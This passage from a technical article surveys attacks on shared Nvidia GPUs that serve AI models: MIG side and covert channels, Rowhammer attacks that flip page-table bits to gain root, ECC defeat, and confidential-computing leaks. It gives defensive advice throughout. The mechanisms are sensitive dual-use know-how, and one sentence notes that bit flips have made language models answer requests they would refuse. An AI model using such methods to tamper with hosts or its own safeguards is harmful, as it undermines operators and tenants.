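Three features of this test made it easier than an attack on a real service. The model took about 40 seconds to write 128 tokens, or roughly 0.3 seconds per token, so an error of 4.6 tokens is about 1.4 seconds. On a service that writes 50 tokens per second, the same timing error would be 70 tokens. The attacker could also tell that a reply had ended because the model's program shut down, whereas a serving engine keeps running between requests. Finally, the researchers appear to have trained and tested the estimate on recordings of the same 20 prompts. The test shows that run time leaks across partitions, but an attacker should expect much larger errors on a production server.

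### Nvidia's reply

According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, Nvidia acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue, saying that the leaks were coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants did not share NVLink. The researchers answered that their attack doesn't require attacker and victim to share a physical NVLink connection, and that tenants on systems with several GH200s could still affect each other through the driver.

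Nvidia is right that the side channels are coarse. They revealed which program was running and roughly how long it ran, but no prompt text, weights or keys, and many customers could accept that.

The covert channels are a different matter, because malicious code in a victim's partition could use them to send out a key. The capacity formula for noisy channels gives these rates:

| Channel between partitions | Raw rate | Error rate | Capacity | 256-bit key | 1 GB |
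|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe link, A100 (Miao and colleagues) | 6.8 kbit/s | 3.3% | 5.4 kbit/s | 48 ms | 17 days |
| Memory barriers, H100 (Gu and colleagues) | not fixed | varies | 1.57 kbit/s | 163 ms | 59 days |
| Counters, GH200 (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | 8.5 kbit/s | 1.5% | 7.5 kbit/s | 34 ms | 12 days |
| The same, with two groups of counters | 15.5 kbit/s | about 5% | 11 kbit/s | 23 ms | 8 days |
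| Driver delay, GH200 (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | 8.1 kbit/s | 4% | 6.1 kbit/s | 42 ms | 15 days |

The GH200 capacities are approximate because the formula covers only flipped bits, while the researchers also counted lost and extra bits as errors. Sending a key would still take only a fraction of a second. The term "coarse-grained" therefore fits what an attacker can observe but understates what a malicious program can send.

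Nvidia's point about NVLink is harder to assess because it is ambiguous. If it refers to the external links between modules, it doesn't apply to the attack, which takes place inside one GH200. The leaks come from the counters and the driver, and the researchers found that the driver caused far more delay than congestion on the link did.

Nvidia may instead have meant NVLink-C2C, the link inside the module. All partitions of a GH200 reach main memory over that link, so tenants who mustn't share it can't share the GPU either. That rule would stop the attack completely, and the researchers' reply doesn't refute it. But MIG on the GH200 would then be suitable only for tenants who trust each other, a much weaker promise than the isolation Nvidia advertises.

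The number of customers at risk depends on whether cloud providers follow such a rule. The researchers controlled both attacker and victim in their tests, so the results don't show that strangers share GH200s in practice. They also didn't test their claim about systems with several GH200s. A customer who rents a partition should ask the provider who else can use the same module.

### Separating the partitions properly

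Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose giving each partition its own counters. This would stop one tenant from taking over another's counters, but it requires changing the hardware. With seven partitions, each would have about 36 counters, which could cover only 72 MB of main memory at a time. A tenant with a large KV cache in main memory might then wait longer for the GPU to move the most useful pages. The researchers did not measure this delay.

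They also suggest isolating each tenant's use of the driver. Nvidia's virtual GPU software gives every virtual machine its own driver, but does not support Arm processors such as the GH200's. Where it is available, the separate drivers still pass their requests to a common manager on the host, so the delay might appear there instead. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite another attack from 2026, MIGraine, that works between MIG partitions even when each is a separate virtual GPU.

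Tenants have fewer options. A tenant who keeps weights and KV caches in GPU memory avoids leaking information through the counters, but not through delays in the driver. Against the barrier attack, Gu and colleagues suggest renting a second partition and issuing random barriers from it. This hides the victim's pattern but can double the rent. Issuing the extra barriers from the victim's own partition would save that money but make the victim's memory operations much slower. Programmers could also merge many short routines into a few long ones, so that the attacker has fewer launches to observe. That takes a lot of work, particularly when the routines belong to a closed-source library.

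Current monitoring is unlikely to help. Existing detectors check the GPU's performance counters for suspicious patterns, but MIG keeps those counters separate for each partition, so a detector in the victim's partition can't observe the attacker. An operator would need to monitor the whole GPU from the host.

Newer hardware may reduce the barrier leak. Nvidia told Gu and colleagues that its Blackwell GPUs isolate partitions more strongly and make the signal harder to separate from noise. The researchers had not tested this, and a much noisier channel might still leak a key.

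Operators can avoid all of these leaks between partitions by giving each tenant a whole GPU, or a whole module for the GH200. The added cost depends on the size of the model. The smallest partition of an 80 GB H100, one-seventh of the GPU, has about 10 GB of memory. That is too little for the 16 GB of weights in Llama-3.1-8B, so a customer with that model needs a larger share anyway. A customer whose model fits in the smallest partition would pay for up to seven times as much hardware. Such customers may find it cheaper to share a GPU with users from the same organisation and keep keys and other short secrets out of any program that runs on it.

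## Bit flips in GPU memory and the driver that trusts the GPU

Besides observing each other, tenants who share a GPU can use a technique called Rowhammer to change each other's data in memory, or to change the tables that keep their data apart. The attack uses only memory accesses that the attacker's program is allowed to make.

### How Rowhammer works

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. To read or write a cell, the chip has to open its whole row. Each time it does, cells in the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. Charge also leaks away on its own, so the chip regularly refreshes every row. In GDDR6, the memory on many workstation GPUs, it does so at least once every 32 milliseconds. If a program opens one row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

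Page tables can't prevent Rowhammer bit flips because they control only which addresses a program uses. Rowhammer depends on distance on the chip, and two tenants' data can lie in adjacent rows. When the attacker's program opens rows that hold its own data, the bit that flips may belong to another tenant. No program requested a write to that bit, so there is no request to block or log.

Newer memory tends to be easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which a bit flipped after 139,000 row openings in DDR3, an older type of server memory, and after 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Chip makers responded with target row refresh, in which the chip looks for rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The chip can track only a few rows at a time, so an attacker can overload this defence by opening many other rows.

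Lin and colleagues carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. With the card's error correction off, they flipped eight bits in four banks (sections of a memory chip). GPUs had seemed harder to attack than ordinary processors because their memory takes about four times as long to respond and Nvidia doesn't publish how addresses correspond to rows. The researchers made up for the slow memory by using many of the GPU's threads in parallel.

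### One wrong bit in a model

Eight flips in half a gigabyte may sound harmless, but the damage depends on which bit flips. A model often stores its weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. Such a number has one sign bit s, five exponent bits that form a number e, and ten fraction bits that form a number f. Its value is normally

(−1)^s · 2^(e−15) · (1 + f/1024).

For the weight 0.5, s and f are 0 and e is 14, or 01110 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips, e becomes 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes

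2^(30−15) = 32,768.

A flip in the lowest fraction bit would only have changed 0.5 to about 0.5005.

Most weights in a neural network lie between −1 and 1, so their top exponent bit is 0. In the FP16 format, flipping that bit multiplies all but the very smallest weights by 65,536. The enlarged weight then dominates the sum it belongs to, and the error spreads through the later layers. In bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits and is common for language models, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Weights stored as 8-bit integers are less vulnerable, because one flip can change a weight by at most half of the format's range.

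Lin and colleagues flipped this bit in five image classifiers and report that a single flip cut accuracy by 56% to 80%. These classifiers normally score between 57% and 80%, so they had almost no accuracy left. Other researchers have used bit flips to make language models answer requests they would normally refuse.

An attacker has to share the GPU with the victim, for instance by taking turns on it, and the victim's weights have to occupy a memory cell that the attacker can flip. The operator can also detect the damage easily by comparing a checksum of the weights with the original. On this evidence, Rowhammer on GPUs looked useful for sabotaging models and little else.

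### From a page table to the whole GPU

That changed when *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used bit flips to take over a GPU and then the server around it. The attack had three stages and ran on the same type of card, again with error correction off.

The attack begins with the GPU's page tables, which are in the same GDDR6 memory as everyone's data. A GPU uses these tables to translate addresses much as a processor does, and each entry contains the number of a physical page. The attacker flips a bit in an entry for their own program, so one of the program's addresses now leads to a different page. Because the page number is in binary, the flip moves the physical address by a power of two. On the test card, different flips moved it by amounts from 16 MB to 32 GB.

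The second stage gives the attacker control of all GPU memory. If the altered entry points to a page containing another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker's program can edit that table with ordinary writes instead of Rowhammer. The program can then enter any page number in the table and read or change that page, whoever owns it. The GPU still checks every access against the page tables, but the checks don't stop the attack because the program can edit those tables.

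Few flips are suitable for this. The researchers found 34 in six banks, and nine were in the right place in a page table entry. The search took about three hours for each usable flip. After that, the attack took less than 20 seconds.

The driver normally keeps page tables well away from user data, where they are hard to reach. But once that area is full, the driver places new tables among user data, and an ordinary program can fill the area. The researchers suggest that Nvidia keep page tables and user data permanently apart in memory.

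### Why the IOMMU allows the last stage

A GPU page table entry also has a field for the type of memory, so the entry can point to the server's main memory instead of the GPU's. An attacker who changes this field can make the GPU read and write main memory by DMA. The IOMMU is the unit that limits which addresses a device can reach. If it is off, the GPU can reach all of main memory, but if it is on, the GPU can reach only the buffers that the driver has set aside for it.

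One of these buffers holds a queue of messages. A small processor on the GPU, which runs Nvidia's own firmware, uses the queue to notify the driver of events. The driver's programmers assumed that nothing else would write to the queue, so the driver uses the messages without checking them properly. After the second stage, an ordinary user's program can write to it too. The IOMMU can't distinguish the program's writes from the firmware's, because it identifies the GPU as a whole and not the part that made the request. Checking the address doesn't help either, because the GPU is supposed to use that address.

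Lin and colleagues changed the length given in one of these messages. The driver copies each message into a fixed-size buffer in kernel memory, so the false length made it copy too much and overwrite data beyond the buffer, including addresses it would use later. The researchers could use these addresses to make the driver write four bytes anywhere in the kernel, which was enough to change their program's user ID to 0, the ID of the administrator account, root.

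The server's processor corrupted that part of the kernel while running the driver. The GPU could not have written there itself, but the IOMMU doesn't check the processor's writes. Blocking the GPU's access to the message queue would have prevented the attack, but the driver can't work with the GPU without the queue.

Unlike a bit flip, this last stage depends on an ordinary programming mistake, which Nvidia can correct. The driver could copy each message to a private area and check the copy's length and other values before using it. That may take some work, since the researchers found dozens of places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. Their method worked on driver versions 545 to 580 and, with simulated bit flips, on two newer or smaller GPUs. They assumed that the attacker could learn certain kernel addresses through some other leak, which earlier research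 has shown to be possible.

### What the attackers could steal or damage

An attacker who controlled only GPU memory could steal encryption keys. The victim in this test used cuPQC, Nvidia's library for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Each private key stayed in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, but copying the whole memory takes more than ten seconds, so the attacker had to work out in advance where a key was likely to appear. The researchers recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges.

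If a server reuses its key, each exchange gives the attacker another chance to steal it. With an independent 4.4% chance each time, the probability of success after n exchanges is 1 − 0.956ⁿ, which passes one half at the 16th exchange. A server that makes a new key for every exchange loses only the sessions whose keys leaked. The researchers also copied model weights from a language model server. Weights were easier to steal because they stay in memory for as long as the service runs.

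In another test, the researchers changed the program that used the weights rather than the weights themselves. cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, had 5,436 branch instructions in GPU memory. Disabling just one reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the test set's 1,000 categories. Finding the right instruction beforehand took less than two hours.

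Lin and colleagues call this attack stealthy. An operator would almost certainly notice a classifier that is always wrong, but might have great trouble finding the cause, because the weights would pass a checksum, the model would run at nearly its normal speed, and users can't inspect the code in GPU memory. A change that made a model wrong only occasionally would be more worrying, but the researchers did not look for one.

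Root access has the widest consequences because the attacker can read prompts in main memory, copy weights from disk and install software that remains after the attack. Any program with permission to use the GPU could take over the machine, including one that a user downloaded and ran without administrator rights, so the attack doesn't require a second tenant on the GPU.

### GDDRHammer and GeForge

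Two other teams independently reached similar results at about the same time. Sims's *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* attributes GDDRHammer to researchers at UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech. The attack disturbs a row from both sides instead of one, which produces many more flips. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* gives an average of 129 flips per bank on the A6000, and a later comparison by the Toronto group gives 94.8, compared with about two for GPUHammer.

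*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, describes an attack that changes the page directory, a higher-level table that points to the page tables. A bit flip there can redirect a whole table of addresses. Tom's Hardware reports 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000.

Both attacks can reach all of the server's main memory, but only if the IOMMU is off. Computers often come with it off, and Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes this as the default in the machines' startup settings. Turning the IOMMU on blocks this route from the GPU to the server, but the attacker would still control the GPU's memory and could still use GPUBreach to reach the driver.

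| Attack | Flips per GB on the A6000 | What the flips changed | IOMMU | Furthest reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Model weights | Makes no difference | A model that gives wrong answers |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | GPU page tables | Must be off | All GPU memory and main memory |
| GeForge | 18 | GPU page directory | Must be off | All GPU memory and main memory |
| GPUBreach | 45 | GPU page tables | On or off | All GPU memory, then root on the server |

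GPUBreach got further than GDDRHammer with about a seventeenth as many bit flips per gigabyte. A single flip in the right place is enough for an attack, so a card that rarely produces flips isn't necessarily safe.

### How error-correcting memory works

All four attacks assumed that error correction was off. Memory with an error-correcting code (ECC) stores check bits with the data and uses them to detect and correct wrong bits. The common type can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two.

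A toy code that stores every bit four times has the same properties. It writes 0 as 0000 and 1 as 1111:

- If one bit flips, 0000 becomes 0001. This is closer to 0000 than to 1111, so the memory restores the 0.
- If two bits flip, the result is 0011, which is equally close to both. The memory can report an error but can't repair it.
- If three bits flip, the result is 0111. The memory takes this for a 1 with a single wrong bit, flips the fourth bit as well and returns the wrong value without a warning.

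Real codes need far fewer check bits, but they work on the same principle. Any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits, so a pattern with three flipped bits can be one flip away from a different valid pattern.

On workstation GPUs with GDDR6, ECC's check bits take up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB of the A6000's 48 GB, and ECC can slow the card down by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default. Leaving ECC off was understandable before GPUBreach, especially for a customer who wasn't sharing the card, because the only known attack on these GPUs could do little more than corrupt someone else's model.

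Nvidia doesn't publish its code. The Toronto group inferred from experiments that one check byte protects each 16-byte block. That can't be quite right if the code really detects every double error. To correct all single errors and detect all double ones, an ordinary (linear) code with r check bits and k data bits needs

2^(r−1) ≥ k + r.

With 8 check bits and 128 data bits, the left side is 128 and the right side is 136, so 8 check bits are too few. Nine would be enough. Either Nvidia arranges the bits differently, or its error-correcting code misses some double errors. In the second case, attackers could get past it more often than the researchers' counts suggest.

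### How GPUThor defeats ECC

ECC stopped the earlier attacks because flips were too rare for two of them to land in one block. If n flips fall at random among m blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

n² / (2m).

Doubling the number of flips produces four times as many double errors, in which two flips land in the same 16-byte block. Four banks of an A6000 contain about 33.5 million such blocks. GPUHammer produced 22 flips there in a repeat test, so the expected number of double errors is about seven in a million, and an attacker is very unlikely to see one.

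*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) greatly increased n. Earlier attacks spent much of their time on rows that served only to overload the chip's defence. GPUThor spends more of its time on the rows next to the target and accounts for how often the defence acts. The researchers also had to stop the GPU from merging repeated requests for the same row. They compared the old and new attacks on four Nvidia Ampere workstation cards with ECC off. The expected numbers below come from the formula above.

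| Card | Flips in four banks, GPUHammer | Flips in four banks, GPUThor | Double errors expected by chance | Double errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 10 | 13 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 10 | 15 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 266 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 49 | 53 |

The last two columns are close, so chance explains most of the double errors. An attacker who causes a great many flips can get two into one block without a special trick. The A5000 also had two blocks with three flips, the kind of error that ECC can miscorrect.

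The researchers then turned ECC on, but only on the A6000, because the other three cards were rented and the cloud provider did not let customers turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack reaches root on all four cards with ECC on, but the paper doesn't support that. The A5000 would probably do worse than the A6000, given its higher rate of double errors, but that is an estimate.

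With ECC on, the A6000 reported 94 errors that it detected but could not correct, about one per hour of hammering. Each error stops every program on the GPU and forces a reset. If a cloud server takes 0.3 hours to recover, an attacker could keep it out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card marked itself as defective. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

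The GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, and its programs could use the corrupted data during that time, although detection should at least prevent this. If the corrupted data was a page table, the attacker had time to finish the attack. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable positions. Starting from one of these, the researchers gained root in under a millisecond on a server with the IOMMU off.

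They also found one triple flip that ECC miscorrected without stopping anything. With no time limit, they could use the GPUBreach method to gain root even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU still makes the attack much harder on a card with ECC, because the attacker has to find one of these rare silent errors instead of a fairly common double flip.

ECC also makes the attack much slower. With ECC off, GPUThor took 1.1 minutes to gain control of the A6000's memory, starting from scratch. With ECC on, the preparation alone took about four days. Someone who rents a card for an hour is unlikely to finish it, but a long-term customer could.

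### Which GPUs are at risk

All the successful attacks have been on cards with GDDR6 memory, nearly all from Nvidia's Ampere generation, launched in 2020. GPUThor produced no flips on the newer Ada cards that the researchers tried, or on the A10, an Ampere server card, but they tested only 1 GB of memory on each. These cards may have a better defence against Rowhammer, or they may need a different attack.

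Most large AI services run on data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, which use a different type of memory, HBM. Lin and colleagues knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on such GPUs when they published *GPUBreach* in May 2026. *GPUThor* reports a test on one, the A30, that produced no flips. It also reports that the A100's ECC has the same weakness against triple flips, but an attacker would first have to produce those flips. TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA* overstates this finding by describing the attack as feasible on the A100.

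HBM is vulnerable in principle, since researchers with special test equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after around 20,000 openings. That is not far above the 12,300 to 15,800 that GPUThor's four cards needed. An attacker who can only run programs on the GPU has less control than this equipment gives, and must also get past the chip's defences. HBM3 and GDDR7, the newest types, add error correction inside the memory chip. Attackers have already defeated similar protection in DDR5, a recent type of main memory, so a future attack on GPUs with these newer memory types would not be very surprising.

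Nobody had reported Rowhammer attacks outside research when Sims wrote about GDDRHammer in 2026.

### Nvidia's advice and the available repairs

In July 2025, after GPUHammer, Nvidia advised customers to turn on ECC on its workstation and data-centre GPUs, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Nvidia issued another notice on 21 August 2026, after the Toronto group told the company about GPUThor. TecnoAndroid reports that this notice recommends combining ECC with isolation.

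The advice is sound. ECC reduces usable memory and speed by a few percent, and lengthens the attack from about a minute to several days. Turning on the IOMMU as well rules out the 26 double errors that would otherwise have led to root access. But cloud customers can't always change these settings themselves, as the researchers found with their rented cards.

Giving each tenant a whole GPU stops one tenant from flipping another's bits, but not from attacking the server through the driver. Containers don't prevent that attack, because they share the server's kernel. A virtual machine with its own GPU should be safer, because the driver runs inside the virtual machine and the IOMMU restricts the GPU to that machine's memory. An attacker who took over the kernel would control only the virtual machine they were already renting. None of the Toronto papers tests this arrangement. The researchers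 also say they don't know how MIG partitions or Nvidia's confidential computing affect GPUBreach.

Operators can watch for an attack in progress by monitoring the GPU's count of the errors that ECC corrects. Thousands of corrected errors in a day would be a strong sign of hammering, but Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Ordinary users can also read the counter, which helps attackers find the cells that flip.

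A lasting fix has to come from the hardware. Memory chips could count how often each row opens and refresh its neighbours before any bit can flip. The GPU could also store a cryptographic check value with each page table entry, which an attacker couldn't forge with a few flips, and refuse to use any entry that failed the check. A stronger error-correcting code would tolerate more flips but need more memory for check bits. The researchers have not measured the overhead of any of these defences on a GPU. Some could also create new information leaks. Refresh management, already present in some GDDR6X chips, makes the memory pause when a program opens rows too often, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues showed in *Not So Refreshing* (2025) that attackers can exploit it.

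## Encrypting the path between the processor and the GPU

The machine's operator, or anyone else who can tap the PCIe link, can read a customer's data without the Rowhammer attack or timing leak that another tenant would need. The link carries everything the processor sends to the GPU, and ordinary servers don't encrypt it. In *Hermes Attack* (2021), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues recorded this traffic while GPUs ran neural networks, then reconstructed the networks from this traffic alone with no loss of accuracy.

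The link carries the model's weights and the commands that launch each routine on the GPU, and an attacker can work out the model's layers from these commands. Encrypting the model file on disk doesn't prevent this, because the service has to decrypt the file before the GPU can use it.

A confidential virtual machine alone doesn't protect data sent to a GPU for processing. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's private memory, so the host can't read it and devices can't reach it by DMA. Disks and network cards work well under this restriction because they can store or send data that a program has already encrypted. A GPU has to calculate with the data, so it needs a key to decrypt the data and a safe place to keep the decrypted copy.

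### How Nvidia extends the protection to the GPU

Nvidia introduced the first commercial version of confidential computing on GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, outline how it works, and Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, worked out many details that Nvidia had not published. The GPU must be attached to a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The set-up then goes as follows:

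1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The reset deletes old keys and wipes the GPU's memory.
2. The GPU's security processors start in a fixed order. The foundation security processor checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware for the GPU system processor, which manages the GPU's resources. A secure processor called SEC2 starts last. Its job is to check signed commands and decrypt data.
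3. The GPU blocks the host from most of its control registers and most of its memory.
4. The Nvidia driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU system processor carry out a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which both sides compute the same secret without sending it over the link.
5. The customer's software requests an attestation report from the GPU and checks it. The GPU accepts programs only after this check.
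6. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU deletes the keys and clears its memory again.

On an H100, the driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from the shared secret. Each of the GPU's eight copy engines, which move data in and out of its memory, has four keys. The GPU system processor and SEC2 have six each. An attacker who obtained one key could therefore read only part of the traffic.

### Copies through a staging buffer

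The GPU can't reach the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a staging buffer, which Nvidia calls a bounce buffer. This is ordinary shared memory that the host can read. To send a prompt to the GPU, software in the virtual machine encrypts the tokens in private memory and writes the ciphertext to the staging buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext by DMA, decrypts it and stores the tokens in a protected region of GPU memory. The GPU encrypts its results and returns them through the staging buffer, and the virtual machine decrypts them in private memory.

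The software uses AES-GCM, which adds an authentication tag to each encrypted message. If the operator changes even one bit in transit, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message. Each side also counts messages and uses its own count to decrypt the next one. If the operator resends a recorded message, the receiver's count has changed since the original, so the message fails the same check.

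The protected region can take up most of the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues give 90% as an example, which would be 72 GB on an 80 GB H100. Once a compute engine has used data from the protected region, the GPU stops that engine from reaching any other memory. A program therefore can't copy a decrypted prompt into the unprotected part, where the host could read it. The copy engines and the GPU system processor can move data out, but they encrypt it first.

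Data inside the protected region is unencrypted, so Nvidia relies on blocking access to it. An H100's memory chips are in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap the wires between them. Nvidia considers this impractical and doesn't try to defend against it.

### How the GPU proves what it is

Encryption does not protect data if the driver has agreed on keys with an impostor. Each GPU therefore has a secret identity key that Nvidia burns into its fuses during manufacture. As it starts up, the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key, so different firmware would produce a different key. The GPU uses the attestation key to sign a report containing 64 records, each with a cryptographic fingerprint of part of its firmware or settings.

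A verifier in the virtual machine first checks a chain of five certificates that connects the attestation key to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, since an attacker might have tampered with the copy from the driver. It also queries an Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It then checks the signature on the report and compares the fingerprints with a list of correct values from Nvidia.

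A customer who checks a GPU's attestation report can refuse to use the GPU if it runs old firmware with known flaws, which secure boot alone might accept. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* recommends checking before handing over secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights. But attestation is reliable only if the keys used to sign the reports are secure, and researchers have forged reports and passed off reports from other machines.

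### Where the trust boundary moves

Confidential computing on GPUs puts the GPU inside the trust boundary and keeps out the hypervisor, the host operating system, the management controller, everyone who runs them, and the PCIe link. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the management controller can still read the GPU's general health but cannot reach a tenant's data. Nvidia also turns off the GPU's performance counters, a known source of leaks.

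The customer still has to trust the maker of the server's processor and the software in their own virtual machine, including the Nvidia driver. They also have to trust Nvidia more than before, because it builds the GPU, signs the firmware and runs the services that decide which certificates and firmware versions are valid. Most of the code is closed, so outsiders can't easily check it.

Nvidia doesn't promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks or denial of service. Encryption can't stop an operator from cutting the power to a GPU.

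### What researchers found on the H100

Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, presented their analysis of the H100 at the MLSys conference in 2026. Only the kernel part of Nvidia's driver is open source, so they modified it to record what it exchanged with the GPU. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a malicious operator would. They identified six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU:

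| Path | What the operator can see or change | What stays protected |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU system processor, and its replies | Message lengths, sequence numbers and positions in the queue; the operator can change the positions | Contents of commands and replies |
| Small copies through the GPU system processor | Approximate size, from the time a copy takes | Contents |
| Reports of invalid memory accesses | When the GPU adds a new report | Contents |
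| Moving pages between main memory and GPU memory | SEC2's queue positions, commands and completion signals | Details of each move; SEC2 rejects altered commands |
| Clearing freed GPU memory | Commands and completion signals; the operator can forge the signals | SEC2 rejects altered commands |
| CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPU programs | Unknown, because the software is closed | Probably the contents of large copies |

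The queue of commands for the GPU system processor leaks the most information. The driver encrypts each command but leaves its metadata readable. Some commands take up more than one place in the queue, and an attacker can often identify a command by how many places it takes up. This could show the operator what the driver is doing, but not what the user typed.

The researchers warn that an operator could also change the queue positions to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, but they don't report having done this. If the queue follows the counting rule that Nvidia describes, a command in the wrong place would fail its check, and the GPU would report an error instead of running it. The operator would then have gained little more than another way to stop the GPU.

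Encrypting these messages may also help protect the driver from tampering. In the GPUBreach attack, the driver accepted a message in a similar queue after the attacker had altered it. In confidential mode, an altered message should fail its authentication check. The GPUBreach paper didn't test whether confidential mode stops the attack.

The timing leak reveals something about the driver's routine work but very little about the model. Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 small copies over the life of one virtual machine. Copies of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than the rest, while those between 8 and 256 bytes all took about the same time. Even if every copy had been 4,096 bytes, the total would have been only 18 MB, so a language model's weights clearly don't travel this way.

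The forged completion signals are probably less serious than they sound. SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, so its signal that it has finished clearing some memory has to be unencrypted. An operator could fake this signal, and the driver might then reuse memory that still held old data. But that memory would be inside the protected region of the same virtual machine, and a reset should wipe everything before another customer gets the GPU.

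The largest uncertainty concerns CUDA, which carries the prompts, the weights and the code that runs on the GPU. The researchers saw the CUDA software fetch encryption keys from the driver but couldn't follow what it did with them, so their account of this path is an informed guess. Asad and Grunseid (2026) provide some support for it in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. While copying 8.25 GiB from a newer Nvidia GPU, they counted 17,505 calls to a decryption function, which handled 8.44 GiB in total. Large copies therefore seem to cross the link encrypted. The test doesn't show whether smaller items, such as the settings for each routine, are also encrypted.

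Gu and colleagues also tested how thoroughly the GPU hides its control registers by reading all 16 MB of the register space from the host, four bytes at a time. About 333,000 fields (7.94%) returned a nonzero value in normal mode, compared with 1,042 (0.02%) in confidential mode. One of the values still exposed in confidential mode shows when the GPU has logged an invalid memory access, which the researchers consider low-risk. Nvidia doesn't publish what most of the others mean, so they could be harmless status codes or something more useful to an attacker. The researchers didn't test whether the host could still write to the registers.

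The researchers did not recover any prompts, weights or keys this way. They recommend encrypting the information around each command as well as the command itself, and making all copies take the same time regardless of size. They did not measure the overhead of either change.

The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia's product security team but don't mention a reply. Nvidia's older drivers signed the memory-clearing commands with a key that also had other uses, while newer ones have two keys just for clearing. One of these is an encryption key that the driver doesn't use yet, and the researchers think Nvidia may later use it to hide the commands. It is unclear whether their report led to this change. Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing for Nvidia in August 2025, claim that the staging buffer "contains only encrypted data". That claim is too strong if the buffer includes the shared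 memory for the command queues.

AES-GCM hides the contents of a message but not its length, and the operator can still see when each message appears in the staging buffer. A GPU running a language model sends at least one small result back to the processor for every token it generates, so an operator watching the buffer could probably estimate the length of a reply, at least when the GPU handles one request at a time.

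### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Nvidia has offered confidential computing on three generations of GPU. Accounts differ on what each one encrypts, partly because writers use "encrypted" and "protected" interchangeably. The table is based on Nvidia's own documents, supplemented for Hopper by the H100 analysis.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | Software encryption through a staging buffer | The same, with hardware link encryption as an alternative once the rest of the system supports it | Part of one security domain; Nvidia's overview gives no method |
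| NVLink | No encryption when eight GPUs work together | Encryption across up to eight GPUs | Part of the same domain, across 72 GPUs; no method given |
| GPU memory | Blocked access, no encryption | Blocked access; Nvidia doesn't claim encryption | "Protected"; Nvidia doesn't claim encryption |

Hopper's lack of NVLink encryption matters for large models. A customer can rent eight Hopper GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, in a mode called Protected PCIe, but the GPUs exchange their partial results over NVLink unencrypted. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia chose this for speed. No other tenant uses the links, because all eight GPUs belong to the same virtual machine, but someone who could tap the wiring between the GPUs or the switches could read the traffic. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic.

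Claims that GPU memory is encrypted deserve some caution. Asad and Grunseid write that Blackwell keeps data encrypted in GPU memory, but they were studying speed and assumed the security worked. Nvidia's white paper describes protected memory regions for both Hopper and Blackwell but does not claim that either encrypts data in GPU memory.

Rubin has a similar problem. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 processors, "encrypts every bus". Nvidia's overview describes a single security domain that covers the GPUs, the processors and the links between them, but doesn't specify which links are encrypted. A buyer who needs a particular link encrypted should ask for written confirmation.

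### Encryption in the PCIe link itself

With a staging buffer, the server's processor has to encrypt every byte in software and copy it an extra time. PCIe integrity and data encryption (IDE) moves the encryption to hardware at each end of the link, which encrypts each packet just before it leaves and checks it on arrival, again with AES-GCM.

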